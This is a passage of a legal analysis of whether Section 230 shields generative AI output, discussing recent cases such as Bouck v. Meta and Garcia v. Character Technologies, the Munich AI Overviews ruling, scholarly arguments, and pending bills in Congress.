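Crowell & Moring's August 2026 client briefing, *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, still described Section 230's application to features built on recent generative AI as an issue of first impression, meaning that courts had yet to settle it. Judges have decided several of the best-known chatbot cases on other grounds. The court decided *Walters* on defamation law, and in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* the judge postponed ruling on defences that treat the company as a publisher, as the law firm Quinn Emanuel notes.

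The closest rulings come from the federal trial court in Northern California and concern advertising tools, not chatbots. On 24 March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg decided two cases against Meta over scam ads for Chinese penny stocks. The scammers used the ads to lure people into WhatsApp groups, pushed up the price of a stock and then sold their own shares.

In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors alleged that the scammers had used Meta's Advantage+ Creative, a tool that generates new text and images to promote an advertiser's message. Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. In reasoning quoted in Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced the false statements without the scammers' inspiration, but held that the language "is still the creation of Meta". This is a setback for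 the view that whoever writes the prompt is the only creator. Goldman suggests that the decision could be read to mean that Section 230 does not cover a model's new material but may still cover text that it repeats verbatim from its index or from the user.

The companion case was *Suddeth v. Meta*, which financial professionals brought because scammers had used their names and faces in similar ads. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta's algorithms had amplified the ads, but they blamed only the scammers for making them. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (2026), Seeborg held that Section 230 barred most of the claims. He reasoned that Meta's targeting tools were "content neutral on their own" and that the scammers had chosen to misuse them. He distinguished *Bouck* because Meta's tools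 in that case had allegedly developed the ads' content.

These rulings help separate the AI argument from the dispute over recommendation algorithms. On the same day, the same judge protected Meta for promoting a fraudulent ad but not for allegedly helping to write one. So a court can hold an AI company responsible for its model's words without accepting the Third Circuit's reasoning in *Anderson*, and a critic of *Anderson* can consistently think that chatbots fall outside Section 230.

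*Bouck* is still fairly thin authority. Section 230 is an affirmative defence, so Meta had to show that it applied, and plaintiffs can survive a motion to dismiss by pointing to a factual dispute that might affect the defence, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California explains in *Suddeth*. Seeborg held that Meta would lose its immunity if the evidence bore out the allegations, according to the law firm Finnegan. The allegations will not now be tested, because in June he dismissed the case under a federal securities statute that bars state-law class actions of this kind. The investors had got past Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped to make the false statements, and that argument turned their case into one about securities fraud. Another judge dismissed two similar cases in July for the same reason.

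Two earlier decisions from the same court fit this pattern. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), the court let an impersonated businessman continue his suit because Meta's tools might have affected what the scam ads looked like. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), it held that a platform does not lose Section 230 protection by using AI to moderate its users' content. *Ryan* offers little support to a company whose AI writes the content, because the AI in that case only moderated what other people had written.

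### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

In 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly responsible for false claims in its AI Overviews because the Overviews were Google's own content and not just a list of search results. For some searches, they had linked two local publishers to scams and subscription traps. The court found that the system had confused the publishers with disreputable companies and drawn connections that appeared in none of the linked sources, according to a July article on Techdirt's *liability* page. The court issued a temporary injunction that barred Google from spreading the claims.

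This was a faulty summary, and the Munich court treated it much as an American critic of Section 230 would. But Germany has no equivalent of that statute. European law protects companies that host other people's content, though generally only until they learn that it is unlawful, a limit that the court in *Zeran* rejected for Section 230. The Munich judges also did not have to decide what "creation or development" means, and their injunction was temporary. Their decision does not bind American courts, but a plaintiff such as Keene, who is suing over an AI Overview in Illinois, could make the same factual argument if none of Google's sources called him a murderer.

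## What AI companies would face without Section 230

An AI company that could not use Section 230 would probably turn to the First Amendment, which protects a company's own expression as well as other people's. The amendment limits both the laws legislatures can pass and the damages courts can award, and it is the source of the actual malice rule that Keene has to satisfy. Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment covers a chatbot's answers, which is the legal question about chatbots that Thayer has addressed at length.

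### Thayer's First Amendment argument

In his April 2026 paper, Thayer defends laws to protect children from chatbots. He points out that a chatbot, unlike a librarian, may encourage a child to fall in love with it and hide this from her parents. The Supreme Court has called social media a "modern public square", where people argue with each other and petition their representatives. Thayer thinks a chatbot, like a child's diary, is not a public square.

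The diary is an awkward example. Nobody else reads it, but a law against keeping one would plainly violate the First Amendment.

Thayer recommends that Congress adopt four rules:

- Users would need an account. He compares this to the rule that a landowner whose swimming pool attracts children has to fence it.
- Companies would check a user's age when she opens the account, much as other businesses check ID at the door.
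- A parent would have some control over a child's account, as with a child's brokerage account.
- Companies would publish their assessments of the risks to children. They might also have to disclose how many minors use the service, or how often those minors type words like "suicide".

Thayer expects courts to apply intermediate scrutiny to an age-check requirement that covers every chatbot, regardless of topic. A law passes that test if it advances an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. This seems plausible, and it means he does not really need his claim that chatbots may work more like tools than speakers, because intermediate scrutiny applies to laws that burden protected speech. For mandatory disclosures, he relies on a more lenient test for factual and uncontroversial information. He warns that forcing a company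 to call its product harmful to minors might bring stricter review.

The legal authorities Thayer cites are weaker than his proposals. He relies heavily on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify users' ages. Texas already had the power to keep material that is obscene for minors away from them, and the age check was a way to do that. Thayer acknowledges that most chatbots do not mainly distribute such material, and suggests that states instead rely on their power to protect child consumers. On parental control, he quotes Justice Thomas's view that the founding generation gave parents absolute authority over their children. But the quotation comes from a dissent in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), where the majority struck down California's restrictions on selling violent video games to children.

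### What Moody, TikTok and Garcia decided

Thayer says that the Supreme Court "generally punted" on the First Amendment in *Moody*. The Court did send the cases back to the lower courts, but the majority also explained at length why a platform's curation is expressive. Thayer relies on the majority's footnote about feeds that respond solely to users' behaviour, and infers that AI systems may have weaker protection too. But the Court only left that question open. The footnote also describes feeds that give people what they seem to want without regard to any independent content standards. That does not describe most chatbots well, because companies train them to refuse some requests and to answer others in a particular way. Justice Barrett's separate opinion supports Thayer more, since she doubted whether a platform expresses anything when it leaves moderation to an AI tool, though she did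 not resolve the question either.

*TikTok v. Garland* concerned a law that required TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. Thayer reads the decision as clarifying that a law regulating a platform does not necessarily invite First Amendment review if its main justification has nothing to do with content. This overstates the decision. The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny because of the risk that China would collect Americans' data. The case therefore shows that a law with a strong purpose unrelated to speech can survive review, which is a weaker claim but enough for most of what Thayer proposes.

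*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the only one of the three about a chatbot. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, spent months talking to characters on the Character.AI app, including one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He killed himself on 28 February 2024. (Thayer's paper gives a date almost a year later, after the lawsuit had begun.) His mother, Megan Garcia, sued for negligence, product liability and deceptive practices, among other claims, and in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed.

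Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She left the question open and allowed the company to assert its users' First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words. Thayer reports that the case was continuing to trial, but before he published, the parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle. No appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, so it remains one trial judge's preliminary view.

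### Whether a company's content has to be speech

Thayer's doubt that a chatbot's answer is speech does not contradict the claim that the answer is the company's own content, because Section 230 protection depends on who provided the "information", not on whether the First Amendment protects it. A columnist's deliberate lie about a neighbour, for example, is the columnist's own work but has no constitutional protection.

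Plaintiffs would still face a difficulty with defamation, which requires a statement. It would be odd to sue over a false statement while arguing that the software's output is not expression. Garcia's product liability claims avoided this problem to some extent, because a product defect does not require a statement. But if courts decided that output is not speech, AI companies might lose constitutional protections such as the actual malice rule, which would make them easier to sue for libel than newspapers.

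A platform can say that its selection of posts is its own speech and that the posts are not, but a chatbot's answer is a single text, so AI companies would find that distinction harder to draw. If a company tells one court that the answer expresses its editorial judgement, the next plaintiff will quote that as evidence that the company helped to create it. Thayer's complaint that platforms take inconsistent positions on whether content is their speech would therefore have some force against chatbot companies, though he has not made it against them. Companies can avoid the problem by relying on users' right to receive information, as Character Technologies did, because that right does not depend on who wrote the words.

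### The cost of winning

The defenders' policy case is mostly about the cost of winning a lawsuit. *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation Depends on Robust Section 230* (Inserra, 2026), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, relies on 2019 estimates from Engine, a group that supports start-ups. A motion to dismiss costs roughly $15,000 to $40,000, and sometimes $80,000. Discovery and a trial can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, so a small company may settle a case it would have won. OpenAI could afford the almost two years of litigation it took to defeat Walters, but a start-up selling a homework assistant might not be able to.

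Inserra also worries that liability makes companies remove too much. He says that when Congress withdrew protection for some content related to sex trafficking and prostitution in 2018, platforms deleted lawful material, including sex education and safety advice among sex workers. The equivalent for a chatbot would be refusing to discuss any named person's crimes, even if that person has been convicted. This would block accurate information as well as false accusations. Techdirt goes further and suggests that AI tools could not risk writing fiction. This seems exaggerated, since readers don't normally take a story they asked for as a statement of fact.

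Some of the other evidence is weak. Inserra cites a study by Mike Masnick, Techdirt's founder, in which 28% of social media start-ups succeeded, compared with just under 8% of digital music start-ups, which operate under a less protective copyright law. But music start-ups also have to license songs from a few powerful companies, so it is hard to know how much of the gap is due to liability rules.

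It is also unclear how well the case for protecting hosts carries over to AI. A social media company cannot control what its users write, and the court in *Zeran* worried that hosts could not review everything users post. An AI company cannot review every answer either, but it can test its model, retrain it and filter its output. The threat of liability gives it a reason to do so, but is less useful against errors that nobody yet knows how to prevent.

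Inserra suggests that Section 230 as it stands may offer AI companies little protection. He thinks it is logically consistent to treat generative AI as a continuation of search, but he expects many judges to see it as creating content. He also suggests that Congress could clarify that platform tools which add words, images or substantial graphics count as partial creation, which would seem to exclude most generative AI from protection. He argues instead that AI "may require additional legal protections", partly because Chinese companies are building rival systems and American lawsuits will not slow them down.

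### The Ninth Circuit on early appeals

On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit made Section 230 somewhat less useful to companies that want to get out of a lawsuit early. The case combines thousands of suits alleging that social media platforms are addictive and harmful to young people. The trial judge had ruled that Section 230 barred some of the claims against Meta but not others. Meta appealed immediately, and TikTok joined its arguments.

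Normally a party can appeal only when the case is over. A ruling can be appealed earlier if it conclusively settles a question, the question is important and separate from the merits, and an appeals court could not effectively review it later. Immunity from suit often meets the last condition because a right to avoid a trial is lost once the trial has happened, but a defence to liability does not, since an appeals court can still overturn the judgment. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (FindLaw), Judge Jacqueline Nguyen held that Section 230 is only a defence to liability, and that Meta's appeal also failed the other two conditions.

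Meta's best textual argument came from subsection (e)(3), which says that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law. Nguyen thought this wording might merely overlap with the ban on imposing liability in the same sentence. She pointed out that Congress has used "immune from suit" in other statutes, and that the only other appeals court to decide the issue, the Tenth Circuit, had reached the same conclusion. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) replies that she got the history wrong. It cites Jeff Kosseff, who wrote a book on Section 230 and says that negotiators added the sentence deliberately to prevent litigation. His account makes a drafting accident seem less likely, but it does not explain why Congress did not use the clearer phrase "immune from suit."

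Masnick considers early dismissal the whole point of the law, and warns that more than 3,000 suits can now proceed. He admits that none of the earlier decisions he cites squarely held that companies could appeal immediately. The ruling is narrower than his headline suggests. A judge can still dismiss a claim under Section 230 at the outset, as the trial judge did with some of the claims against Meta. If the judge refuses, the company no longer has a right to appeal before trial. It can ask the trial judge for permission to appeal early, but the judge refused when Meta tried this at a previous stage.

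This matters more for AI companies than for most, because trial judges have little precedent to follow. A chatbot company that loses its motion to dismiss in California may have to go through discovery and a trial before an appeals court considers whether Section 230 covers its output. If the company settles first, as Character Technologies did, the appeals court never considers the question. The ruling could prolong the uncertainty for plaintiffs as well.

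### Carson's case against a new immunity

Carson (2026), in *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, treats early dismissal as a large part of the problem. Carson, a former congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told the Senate Commerce Committee in March that Section 230 had protected an industry nobody understood. In 1996 only 7% of Americans had internet access, and Google did not exist. He argued that the immunity was so broad that courts never worked out ordinary rules for platform liability, and the victims bore the losses. By the time the harms were obvious, the industry had grown and the law had become nearly impossible to change.

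Carson is probably right that an immunity is much easier to grant than to withdraw. But Congress narrowed Section 230 in 2018, and courts have narrowed it too, from *Roommates.com* to the recent social media cases. Carson accepts that it may still cover a site that hosts posts its users made with AI tools.

He also objects to proposals that would block state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules, which he thinks would recreate the same vacuum. He suggests several alternatives. Agencies could set liability standards for different categories of risk and revise them as the technology changes. Companies that pass independent audits could receive some legal protection. Developers could also be required to carry liability insurance, priced according to what their systems can do. Insurance would partly ease the concern about small firms by turning an unpredictable legal bill into a regular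 premium, but start-ups may not be able to afford it, especially while insurers have few past claims on which to base prices.

### The bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the most direct answer in June 2023. Their *No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act* (U.S. Senate, 2023) would withdraw the protection from any claim or charge if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by the service. The bill defines generative AI as a system that can generate novel text, images or other media from prompts or other data that a person provides. It would keep only the protection in subsection (c)(2)(A) for removing objectionable material in good faith.

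Masnick objected in Techdirt that companies are building AI into almost everything, so this definition would soon cover much of the internet. He asked whether a social network would lose its protection just for helping users write better posts, and whether Google would lose it for search summaries. The first worry is partly mistaken, because a service with an AI feature would lose Section 230 protection only for claims whose underlying conduct involved such a feature.

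But "involves" is vague. Suppose a user writes a libellous post and the site's AI tool corrects the spelling. The site would probably keep its protection under the material contribution test, because the tool added nothing unlawful, but it might lose it under the bill. It might also lose protection if it used a generative model to rank other people's posts. Congress could avoid much of this by withdrawing protection only where the service's own model generated the content and made it unlawful.

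Masnick also asked why the senators needed a bill if Section 230 already excluded AI. One reason is Carson's fear that courts would otherwise follow *Zeran*. Senators can confirm the exclusion in a bill without conceding that Section 230 currently covers AI.

Hawley later tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. According to Techdirt's *Josh Hawley Back To Try To Hotline His Awful AI/Section 230 Bill*, groups ranging from the American Civil Liberties Union to Americans for Prosperity signed a letter against the bill. Hawley's office confirms in *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* that the attempt failed on the Senate floor. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. Carson instead urged the Senate to pass legislation from Hawley and Senator Richard Durbin, which he said would make clear that Section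 230 does not apply to generative AI.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's much broader plan, the Trump America AI Act, would end Section 230 for everyone. She released the draft, which is nearly 300 pages long, in March 2026. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* says that repeal would follow a two-year transition. If the critics are right that the statute never covered AI output, repeal would change little for chatbots. It would matter far more to sites that host restaurant reviews or Facebook posts, which would have to rely on the First Amendment and whatever pre-1996 rules courts revived.

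The draft's other provisions would affect AI companies more. According to the *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Blackburn's office, developers would owe users a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm. The federal government, states and private plaintiffs could sue them over defective design or a failure to warn. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would only have removed a defence, leaving plaintiffs to find a claim in existing law, whereas Blackburn's draft would also create new claims.

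The plan was still a discussion draft in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a document from Senator Blackburn's office dated 22 April 2026. Its prospects looked uncertain because Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes full repeal. He fears platforms would censor more to protect themselves from lawsuits, according to IAPP's *Section 230 at 30*.

### The White House framework

Blackburn presents her draft as a way to turn the White House's legislative framework for AI, also from March 2026, into law, but the two differ on liability. The framework recommends that states not penalise AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. This resembles the reasoning behind Section 230, that the wrongdoer should be liable and not the maker of the tool, but it applies to misuse instead of content.

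The recommendation would help AI companies most when a user deliberately does something illegal, such as asking a chatbot for a false story about a rival and then publishing it. It would do little for a company whose chatbot invents an accusation in reply to an honest question, because no third party has broken the law. It is unclear whether "penalise" would cover ordinary suits for damages or only fines and prosecutions. If it covered damages, a developer could escape liability even when its model had added the most harmful details to the false story.

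Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* that the administration was negotiating in June to block state AI laws in exchange for federal online safety laws, including age verification. By mid-September, CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) described Congress as stalled, while some House Democrats wanted to delay a recess until Congress passed AI safeguards.
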